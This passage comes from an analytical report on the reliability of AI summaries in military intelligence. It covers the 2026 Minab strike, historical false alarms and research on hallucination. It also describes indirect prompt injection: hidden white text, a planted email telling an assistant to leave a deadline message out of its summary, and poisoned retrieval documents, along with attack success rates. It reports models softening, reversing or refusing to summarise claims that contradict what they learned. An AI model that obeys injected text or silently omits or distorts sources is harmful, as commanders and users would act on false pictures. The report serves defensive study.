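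Commanders may also have received a later warning. CNN reported that they went ahead despite being told that the intelligence was badly out of date, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. If that is right, better links between databases would not have been enough, because the commanders had the correction and did not act on it.

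AI's contribution is much less clear. It is on the record that US Central Command used Maven Smart System, and that its commander said AI helped his staff process large amounts of data while people kept the final decision. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that investigators concluded over-reliance on AI was one of the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* describes how the staff apparently expected Maven to notice stale or inconsistent intelligence. These claims are credible and consistent with each other, but they rest on anonymous accounts of a document that nobody outside the government can read.

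There is less evidence for stronger claims. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the school as a target. In the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, a person made the final decision. Military Times reports that Claude, then built into Maven, ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, so it may have drafted one for the Minab strike. No such justification is public, and there is no evidence that a language model invented anything about the school.

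Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Former military officials similarly told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. Shanahan, who led Project Maven in its early years, says in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that the command had no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He adds that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism.

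Palantir and the investigators can both be right. The software may have worked as designed, while people trusted it to do something it wasn't designed to do. If the staff believed Maven would flag old data, and Palantir believed this was the staff's job, then nobody was checking for old data.

The same gap could affect text. If an officer asked a language model what was at a certain address, and the model retrieved the old entry from the targeting database, it would answer that the place was a Revolutionary Guard facility. The summary would be faithful to the entry, so a test for hallucination would not catch the error. The officer would need to ask how old the entry was and whether any other system contradicted it.

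In mid-October The Straits Times reported that senior Pentagon officials wanted to withhold the investigation's report until at least after the November midterm elections. Both houses of Congress had added provisions to draft defence bills to force its release. Until the report is released, outsiders can't determine how much of the error was due to AI.

### A distorted intelligence report in 1964

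The Gulf of Tonkin incident is the closest historical match for the ship report, because written signals intelligence led a government to believe in an attack that had not happened. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the USS *Maddox*. On the night of 4 August the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, but none had occurred. Nervous crews in bad weather had misread their radar and sonar.

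Within hours of the reported attack, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, warned that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes looked doubtful and recommended a full evaluation before any further action. But intercepted North Vietnamese messages seemed to give President Johnson's advisers independent proof of the attack. Johnson announced air strikes that evening, Washington time. Three days later Congress passed the resolution that he used as authority for the Vietnam War.

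Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, reviewed the intercepts for a secret history, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, which the agency released in 2005. He found that nearly 90 per cent of the relevant signals intelligence was missing from the reports sent to senior officials, and that this material indicated that no attack had happened. The few reports that did suggest an attack contained serious analytic errors and unexplained changes in translation. In one, the agency had combined two unrelated messages into one. A North Vietnamese message about the loss of two "comrades", probably in the real fight on 2 August, was reported to Washington as the loss of two ships.

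Hanyok did not think politicians had ordered any of this. In his account, analysts made an early mistake and the agency then shaped the evidence to fit it. Like the agency, a language model could join two unrelated messages, pick the wrong meaning of a word, and leave out whatever doesn't fit the answer. The chatbot in the ship case also combined several sources into one false conclusion.

AI might equally have helped in 1964. The decisive problem was that nobody in Washington saw the other 90 per cent. A model that read every intercept and listed those that contradicted the reported attack could have given Johnson's advisers a reason to wait, if somebody had asked for such a list.

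### Three false missile warnings

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that handles missile warning, showed a large Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles at the time. Interceptor aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers took about six minutes to check the satellites and radars directly and find that none had detected a launch. Data from an exercise tape had got into the live warning system, so the displays were showing a realistic attack written for training.

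NORAD later built a separate site for tests. Intelligence agencies that let models search their files have a similar problem, since an old exercise report about a dispersing missile brigade can look exactly like a real report.

The second alarm came on 3 June 1980, when displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then more, then none. The Pentagon's displays showed something different, and NORAD's own showed no attack at all. Bomber crews started their engines while duty officers contacted the warning sites, which had detected no missiles. The officers dismissed the alarm within minutes. Investigators traced it to a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD tested its communication links by constantly sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

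With that design, as with the ship report, false content reached readers in a format they associated with genuine warnings. The 1980 content was obviously strange because the numbers kept changing and the command posts disagreed, whereas a fluent paragraph about a ship's cargo has no such signs of error.

The best-known false alarm was Soviet. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the bunker that monitored the satellites, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Staff watching the satellite's optical picture saw no rocket plumes. Ground radars, which would have detected missiles only later in their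 flight, showed no missiles. Petrov recalled that more than 20 minutes passed before he could be sure. The satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

Most of this account comes from what Petrov said years later, and his superiors would have waited for more evidence than a single satellite system before any launch, so popular claims that he alone prevented a nuclear war are probably exaggerated. The alarm was still dangerous because US-Soviet relations were terrible. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard.

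### What separates the sensor errors from the written ones

| Case | What was wrong | Who noticed | Independent check | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Mistranslated, merged and selectively reported intercepts | Herrick doubted the attack; Hanyok later exposed the reporting | Herrick's review of the action; the omitted intercepts | Doubts within hours, but too late to stop the strikes; public history in 2005 |
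| NORAD, November 1979 | Exercise data on live displays | Duty officers | Direct data from satellites and radars | About six minutes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Missile counts altered by a faulty chip | Duty officers | Disagreement between displays; the warning sites | Within minutes |
| Soviet satellite warning, 1983 | Sunlight mistaken for rocket launches | Petrov | Optical picture and ground radar | Judgement within minutes; certainty after more than 20 |
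| Minab, 2026 | Outdated record of a site | Reportedly an analyst, in 2019 | Satellite images in an unconnected system | About seven years before the strike, without effect |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Chatbot's identification of the cargo | Unnamed officials | Apparently the material behind the report | After aircraft took off; total time unknown |

In all three missile alarms, people resolved the problem in minutes because they could check an instrument that the fault had not affected. The exercise tape had no effect on the radars, and a bad chip in a communications computer could not make a satellite detect a rocket. The officers also knew which instruments to check, because the warning system had been designed around such cross-checks.

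The cases involving written reports went worse. In 1964 the contrary evidence came from the same agency that had distorted the reports, so the people who needed it had no independent source to consult. At Minab the contrary evidence was in a system that the planners did not use. Only the ship case ended well, and there officials had to check the material behind the text themselves, whereas the two-sensor rule makes such a check routine in missile warning.

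Six cases may be too few to generalise from, and people chose them for being dramatic. Written intelligence is often right, and analysts must have quietly discarded plenty of false reports. Still, a plausible cause of the difference is that radar readings can contradict satellite readings automatically, while a false sentence stays in circulation until someone decides to trace it to its source.

This weakness existed before AI, but AI reduces the number of people who have to be wrong for an error to lead to action. Several people handled the Tonkin reports and none corrected them in time, so extra staff do not guarantee that errors are caught. According to CNN, however, one analyst with a chatbot was enough to set aircraft moving in 2026, and one of the sources said that AI lets people reach a bad idea faster.

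### Why near misses cannot give a rate

A probability based on cases like these, such as one AI near miss in the first year of the Pentagon's "AI-first" policy, would mean very little. A near miss becomes public only if a dangerous error occurs, somebody catches it, and somebody then tells a journalist. The number of public cases depends on all three, so it can't show how likely any one of them is.

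Very different numbers of undetected errors can produce the same press coverage. For example, the armed forces might send out 10,000 AI-assisted intelligence reports in a year. If ten contain a dangerous error and officials catch nine, one bad report gets through. If instead 200 contain a dangerous error and officials catch 20, 180 get through. As long as only one of the caught errors reaches the press, newspaper readers would see a single alarming story in both cases.

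The figure of 10,000 is invented because the true number is secret. TechRadar mentions tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil within five months, but most of them were probably unrelated to intelligence.

A rise in near misses would also be hard to interpret. It might mean that models were making more mistakes, that officials had become better at catching them, or that more officials were talking to reporters. Some errors also stay hidden for decades; the public waited 41 years for Hanyok's account of the Tonkin intercepts. If an AI summary misled a commander in 2025 and nobody has noticed, no list of failures includes it. A failure that led to nuclear war might leave no survivors to record it.

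Failures in missile warning are better documented. After the alarms of 1979 and 1980, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater examined NORAD's records and counted 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate whether an attack was under way. They could count them because NORAD recorded its alarms even when nothing dramatic followed. Nobody has published a similar count for AI-assisted intelligence reports, but an agency could produce one if it marked each report that a model had helped to write and logged every correction.

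## Laboratory tests of how accurately models summarise

Researchers have counted errors in language models' summaries of public documents. They compare each summary with its source, so they can also find mistakes that an ordinary reader would not question. The error rates they report range from under 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent, largely because they set models different tasks and count different things as errors.

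### How a model writes a summary

Software joins the documents and the request into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software adds one of the likelier tokens to the text, and the cycle repeats until the summary ends. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before the summary, in which they may go back over the documents. But the basic process has no step that compares a finished sentence with its source.

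Suppose a model summarising an intercept about preparations has written "The brigade is". The intercept makes "preparing" a likely next word, but the model has also learned from many news stories in which a missile brigade in a crisis is often "dispersing". A clear document usually outweighs the influence of those stories, but a vague one may not. The model can also easily drop words like "possibly", because the sentence reads just as well without them.

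It is tempting to blame hallucination on this word-by-word method. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue instead that any system fitted to a large body of text will produce errors, even if the text contains none. Their proof compares two tasks. One is to write true statements, and the other is to sort a mixture that is half true statements and half plausible errors. A model that cannot sort the mixture well cannot write reliably either. For a model that has only learned to imitate its training text, they show that

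error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Both corrections are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and the model is well calibrated. If such a model sorts 10 per cent of the mixture wrongly, at least about 20 per cent of what it writes on that subject will be wrong.

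Some facts, such as birthdays or the name of a brigade's commander, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. But the facts needed for a summary are usually in the documents, so this result matters mostly for details that the model adds from memory.

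Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why hallucinations survive later training applies more widely. Developers refine a model and then compare it with others on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right therefore scores an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". If the test deducted nine points for a wrong answer, the same guess would score an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 90 per cent. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

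Human feedback adds to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training rewards confidence. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because a model can still guess when its search finds nothing conclusive. If a staff officer asks where a brigade is going and no report gives a destination, a model trained this way is too likely to name one.

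Models also have difficulty with conflicting documents. If one report places the launchers on the road and another places them in the garrison, an analyst would ask which report is newer and which source had better access. A model can do this too, especially if asked to. But most summaries in its training text give one coherent account, and the easiest way to write one is to follow one report and leave out the other. Long inputs make this worse, since the model has to omit more and connect facts that are many pages apart.

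### Three reports and a faulty summary

Consider three invented reports about the brigade in the Baltic example:

- Signals intelligence, Monday 22:00. An officer told the 12th Missile Brigade to be ready to leave its garrison by 06:00 on Tuesday. The officer gave no reason or destination.
- Satellite imagery, Tuesday 10:00. All the brigade's launchers are in the garrison. Fuel trucks have arrived at an air-defence regiment next door.
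- Embassy cable, Tuesday 12:00. A contact in an allied service thinks the brigade may be preparing to disperse. The contact may have seen the same intercept.

A model that has to summarise this in two sentences might write: "Multiple sources confirm that the 12th Missile Brigade is dispersing to forest sites. Fuel trucks reached the brigade on Tuesday morning."

| In the summary | In the reports | Error |
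|---|---|---|
| "to forest sites" | No destination | Invented detail |
| "Fuel trucks reached the brigade" | The trucks went to the regiment next door | Wrong link between two true facts |
| "Multiple sources confirm" | One intercept, and a contact who may have seen it | Lost source attribution |
| "is dispersing" | "may be preparing to disperse" | Hedge turned into certainty |
| Nothing | All launchers still in the garrison four hours after the deadline | Omission of the dissenting report |

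The error about the forest sites is the easiest of these to catch, because a reader who searches the reports for the sites will find nothing. The error about the fuel trucks is harder to catch, because the reports do mention the trucks, the brigade and Tuesday morning.

The omission is probably the most dangerous error, and a test of faithfulness would miss it. Suppose the model had written, "An officer told the 12th Missile Brigade to be ready to leave by 06:00 on Tuesday, and an allied contact thinks it may be preparing to disperse." The reports support every word, but a commander who read this summary would not learn that the launchers had not moved, which is the most useful fact in all three reports.

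Most automatic measures also combine the different kinds of error into one score. *CHI* (2026) points out that a summary with three wrong names therefore gets the same score as one with three wrong numbers. To judge whether a model was safe for warning reports, an agency would need a separate error rate for each row of the table, especially the last.

### How researchers count errors

Researchers either ask people to compare a summary with its source or use a second model to do it. People are slow and expensive, so the largest tests use a model. Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs the best-known one. It asks each language model to summarise several thousand articles using only the information in the text. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below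 0.5. A summary with one wrong date therefore counts as much as one that is mostly invented. The rate excludes articles that the model refuses to summarise.

A detector's mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 summaries contain an error. A detector that finds eight of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 990 good summaries will flag about 28 summaries, nearly three times the true number. Small differences between the best models' scores may therefore come from the detector's mistakes.

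Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, checked four model judges against his own marking of 100 items from disaster reports. The judges agreed with him on 79 to 91 per cent of the items they marked, but only one reached his threshold of 0.7 on a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. He also tested BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and found that it scored the more complete reports lower in all three main disasters he studied. A contractor that chose a model by its BERTScore might therefore pick the one that leaves out the most.

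Human raters can also misjudge summaries, because a smooth style can hide missing content if researchers ask only which summary they prefer. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) therefore asked raters to score faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and conciseness separately. They also argue that some earlier studies were unfair to human writers by counting any fact from outside the source as a hallucination, even if it was true background. Such background is welcome in intelligence, but the stricter rule has some merit there because readers can't tell true background from invention if they can't trace it to a source.

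### How far error rates have fallen

The best model's error rate on short, simple articles fell by about three-quarters between November 2023 and April 2025, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. GPT-4 had the best result in November 2023, with errors in 3.0 per cent of its summaries. By April 2025 the best model's rate was 0.7 per cent, and GPT-4.5's was 1.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because Vectara changed its error detector between the two dates.

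Vectara then decided the test had become too easy to separate the leading models, and introduced a harder one in late 2025. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some of them very long, on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest error rate, at 3.3 per cent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10 per cent, and the new and much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent. The models made more errors on longer and more technical articles.

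A model that is better at mathematics or programming therefore does not necessarily summarise more faithfully. One possible reason is that Vectara instructs models not to make inferences, so a model that works out something the article only implies may lose marks even when it is right. An intelligence agency might want such inferences, but would want the model to label them.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from Liu and colleagues, who compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models. The source material came from five collections, including very long texts, scientific papers and EU laws. Three raters marked each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above the model's in 66 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale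 for faithfulness and informativeness, but raters found GPT's and Claude's summaries more coherent.

These gaps are modest, and the study did not compare the models with tired analysts who had only minutes to write during a crisis. But the lead on faithfulness and informativeness grew in all five collections when Liu and colleagues used newly written human summaries, which the models could not have seen in training. The study gives no error rate comparable to Vectara's, so it can't extend the trend from 2023. It also doesn't cover models released since the study.

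Liu and colleagues also found that the models' summaries resembled one another. The models used a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences than people, and followed the order of the source more closely. An analyst often moves the most important fact from the last page of a source to the first line of a summary. Because the models write alike, a second summary from another company's model may be a less independent check than it appears.

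One of the five collections, DiverseSumm, contains 245 news stories with ten articles on each. It comes from *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (Huang et al., 2024), which measured how much of the information that differed between articles reached the summary. GPT-4 included less than 40 per cent of it on average. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may well do better. Unlike Vectara's test, which uses only one source per summary, this kind of test would detect a missing report about launchers in a garrison.

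### Overstated claims and lost sources

Scientific papers are a good test of whether a model keeps a claim within its limits, because researchers choose those limits carefully. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, checking for small changes that broaden a finding, such as turning "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B broadened findings in 26 to 73 per cent of their summaries. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such a generalisation.

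In the same study, newer models tended to do worse than older ones, and asking models to avoid inaccuracies made overgeneralisation more likely. These results suggest that the problem may not go away by itself, although the models all date from 2025 or earlier and the first result may no longer hold. In intelligence, the equivalent error would be to report an order to one brigade as "Russia is alerting its missile forces". A detector might well pass that sentence, because the subject and the direction of the claim are right.

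The largest study of lost sources, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), examined answers about the news. For the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31 per cent of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20 per cent.

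The 45 per cent figure covers more than errors in summarising, because the assistants had to find their own sources on the web and the journalists also marked them down for missing context and for opinions presented as fact. But the task resembles that of a chatbot answering an officer's question from a document store. The faults in attribution are the most worrying for that officer, because analysts weigh a claim by asking who made it and how that person could know.

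### Words of probability

A model might misuse the official US scale of probability words because it misinterprets them or swaps one for another while rewriting a sentence.

Misunderstanding expressions of probability seems to be the smaller problem. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 such expressions a number between 0 and 100. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people had in 20 earlier studies, but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. There was weak evidence that this difference was larger for negative words such as "unlikely". A few models did no better than chance at turning a number into a word and then back into a number.

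The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. People disagree widely about the word, and some take it to mean almost no chance. It is not on the official US scale, but it does appear in raw reports and foreign cables. If a model had to translate "a possible dispersal" in a cable into the official vocabulary, the models' average estimate would correspond to "roughly even chance", while the average person's would correspond to "unlikely".

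Petridis and colleagues tested the words on their own, so they did not measure how often a model replaces "likely" with "very likely" when it summarises a document. They cite earlier research by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same word a higher probability when the statement attached to it matched what they had already learned than when it did not. A source's "probably" could therefore become stronger or weaker in a summary depending on what the model had learned before it saw the report.

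### Claims that contradict what a model has learned

A model's prior beliefs can also change the claim itself. To measure this, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of short documents for *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. The documents in each pair had the same format and almost the same wording, and each presented its main claim as the conclusion of a large study. One claim agreed with what models believe and the other conflicted with it. The models were asked only to summarise, so a faithful model should have reported both claims equally well, with a separate warning if it thought one was false.

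Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported about 99 per cent of the agreeable claims faithfully but only 66.7 per cent of the others. Every model given the usual safety and helpfulness training showed some gap, and larger models often had a wider one. Some models softened "confirmed" to "claims", some added a correction, and some treated the document as fiction. On sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, one version of Tulu 3, an openly available model, reversed the claim in 46.9 per cent of documents without flagging the change. Claude reversed the claim in 1.3 per cent of these documents and refused to summarise 46.6 per cent, which would be inconvenient in a crisis but noticeable to the reader.

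Asking for step-by-step reasoning made several models report claims less faithfully. Under that instruction, Claude reported only 10.3 per cent of the conflicting claims faithfully, because it tended to start assessing whether the document was credible. Zahraei and colleagues traced much of the general effect to a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the gap between agreeable and conflicting claims grew from 4.2 to 31.2 percentage points after this stage.

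This problem would probably not affect most reports about missile brigades. Models were nearly as faithful to one version of a claim as to the other on political, historical and unsettled scientific questions, where their training gives them no firm answer. Nor would training give a model a firm answer on whether the 12th Missile Brigade is in its garrison. The risk is greater for a true report that contradicts what the model has learned, for example that a country without nuclear weapons has just tested one. If the test took place after the model's training ended, the report would look like misinformation. Zahraei and colleagues did not include such cases, but governments need a warning system most for surprising reports.

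### Tests on material like intelligence

Kumar's study of disaster reports is probably the public test closest to the work of a military watch office. Two DeepSeek models drafted daily situation reports on five disasters, including Cyclone Idai in 2019, from samples of up to 400 tweets. Kumar compared 261 of these reports with 121 by the United Nations, the Red Cross and other organisations. He listed 15 kinds of information that professionals include, such as casualties, sources and road access, and scored each report on how many it covered.

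By that measure, the best set of machine reports on Idai was level with the professional ones, at 0.827 against 0.821, though a different judge scored the professional reports higher. In the three main disasters, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures that officials had published on the same day. They were also less likely than the professional reports to give their own date, issuing organisation and report number, for every disaster and every judge.

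Between 85 and 90 per cent of the models' figures also appeared in that day's tweets, and a hand check of 25 such matches confirmed 24, so the models had not made up most of their numbers. Most of the official figures were not in the tweets, so even a better model could not have supplied them from the same input. The result had every expected heading and, like the report on the Chinese ship, looked more reliable than it was.

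Other tests on such material are less informative. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had Microsoft Copilot summarise a handbook and a mission report and thought it did well, but used no scoring method. When they repeated a conversation about military uses on another day, Copilot gave different suggestions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research, sets a demanding standard for finished work, in which every claim is traceable, confidence is calibrated, disagreement between sources is visible, and an analyst reviews the work for errors. None of the papers it covers shows a system that fully meets this standard. In one evaluation, models could write structured drafts when they sorted and searched material, but none produced reports that analysts would accept on the harder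 question of who was behind a complex cyberattack.

### Secret, contradictory and deceptive sources

Error rates on classified material could be higher or lower than in public tests. Intercepts contain slang, code names and half-finished sentences, often in translation, and a model may have seen little text like them. But many intelligence reports are short and follow a fixed format, which should make them easier to summarise than Vectara's longest articles. Caballero and Jenkins (2024), in *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, think that models can support commanders if first trained on military vocabulary. They also warn that hallucinations in wartime summaries could be catastrophic if senior officials rely on the summaries, but offer no measurements.

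The usual scoring methods can reward false statements when sources contradict each other. A detector checks whether the documents support a sentence. If one report puts the launchers in the garrison and another puts them on the road, a sentence giving either location can pass, including the false one. The detector would also have to check whether any document contradicts the sentence and whether the summary mentions the disagreement.

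Deception is a more basic problem, because a faithfulness test can't detect that a radio message was staged, just as it couldn't have detected that the record of the Minab school was outdated. Checking claims against outside knowledge, as Liu and colleagues did, works for public facts, but no reference work lists a missile brigade's current location. An adversary may also write text to mislead the model, which requires different tests.

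Researchers could use old cases to test models on all three kinds of source. For example, they could give a model declassified intercepts from the Gulf of Tonkin, along with the mistaken reports that reached Washington, and check whether its one-paragraph summary includes the evidence against a second attack. They would have to change the names and dates, because any current model has been trained on later accounts that say the second attack never happened.

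## Laboratory tests of deliberate manipulation

An adversary who expects a language model to read a document can write that document to manipulate the model. In laboratory tests, researchers have manipulated models with hidden instructions, planted documents and crafted training text. These attacks differ in how much the adversary must control and how easily people could notice them.

### Instructions hidden in a document

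Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request and the documents as one text. Developers train models to follow the request and to treat the documents as information, but models learn this distinction from examples, and nothing in their basic design enforces it. A sentence in a document that reads like an instruction can therefore change what the model does.

In early attacks, users typed the instructions themselves. In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could instruct somebody else's assistant by placing text on a page it would later read, which they called indirect prompt injection. They tried it on Bing's chatbot, which then used GPT-4, and on their own test applications. Among other things, they got assistants to give wrong summaries and to leave particular sources out of an answer. They demonstrated the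 attacks but did not measure success rates, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Still, these are the attacks that matter most for intelligence.

To insert an instruction, an adversary needs to control only one of the documents that the model reads, and needs no access to the model or the network. The instruction can be to make almost any change to the summary, such as leaving out a report or a doubt about its source, and someone who reads only the summary sees a normal paragraph.

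Someone who opens the original may see nothing odd either. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council web page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants, one of which was to say that a £52 subscription was free. Four reached the model as ordinary text, and three of those were invisible to human visitors. Software that extracts text from a web page usually ignores the formatting that hides it, so white text on a white background is extracted like any other.

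People already use this trick outside the laboratory. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* lists hidden requests for favourable reviews in scientific papers from 14 institutions, and hidden instructions in about 1 per cent of 196,682 résumés. In July 2026 a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut scattered tiny white text through a court motion, telling any AI model to agree with him, and the court sanctioned him. These people wanted a job, a publication or a legal victory, and they needed little technical skill. An intelligence service would have more skill and would take more care to avoid discovery.

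The security company Gray Swan tested such attacks in a public competition that it ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each contestant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a web page, within a longer task. In most scenarios they had to make the model do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3 per cent of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant.

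In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user got a summary with no hint that anything was missing. In the Baltic example, the same method could make a summary omit the satellite report that shows the brigade's launchers still in their garrison.

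The contestants had advantages that a foreign intelligence service would probably lack. They saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could watch the response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, not as an estimate of success in real use. But the contestants were members of the public competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes over about three weeks, and a state could spend far more time and money.

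### How well current models resist injected text

Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. Gray Swan turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts at each scenario. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures, in which the attacker's success rate was 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a fall from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent between two OpenAI models.

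The range across all developers is much wider. Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for a model from Nvidia. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also gives a figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

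| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Source, all 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security, July |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica, December |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI, September |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Schneier on Security, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% or 27.0% | Schneier on Security, July; OpenAI, September |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti, December |
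| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica, December |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ, probably because the companies used different sets of attacks, so small differences in this table mean little, but large ones matter. Models at the bottom tend to be open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the model's files and anyone can run them on their own computers. An armed force that wants to keep its model on an isolated network for security may well choose one of these, because it can run the model without any company's help. It could then end up with a model that is less resistant to attacks.

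An adversary who plants many documents can have a high chance of succeeding at least once, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In an older Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, so the formula gives 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6 and 63 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attempts were evidently not independent. One likely reason is that a model that withstands one attack in a scenario tends to withstand the next attack there too.

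Results also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 per cent of the time, and 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 40 tasks, found an average success rate of 19.6 per cent across a mixture of old and new models. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It also noted OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

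In OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks. That is an excellent result for someone shopping online, but if an intelligence agency's software read 10,000 hostile pages and resisted attacks at the same rate, about 21 of them would still work.

None of these figures measures how often an attacker can distort a summary. Most of the tests measure whether the model took a harmful action, such as sending out private data or approving a payment. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in Gray Swan's competition, an attack counted as successful only if the model carried out a particular action. An instruction to call a movement "routine" requires no such action. Without testing, it is unclear whether such an instruction would succeed more often than the attacks in these tests, because developers have trained their models hard against theft and destruction, or less often,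 because misreporting a source directly contradicts the user's task.

### False documents in a searchable store

An adversary can also change a summary by planting a document that contains no instructions for the model. When a model uses retrieval, software turns the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then gives the model the few documents closest to the question. The planted document therefore has to rank among those few, and its content has to lead the model to the false answer the adversary wants.

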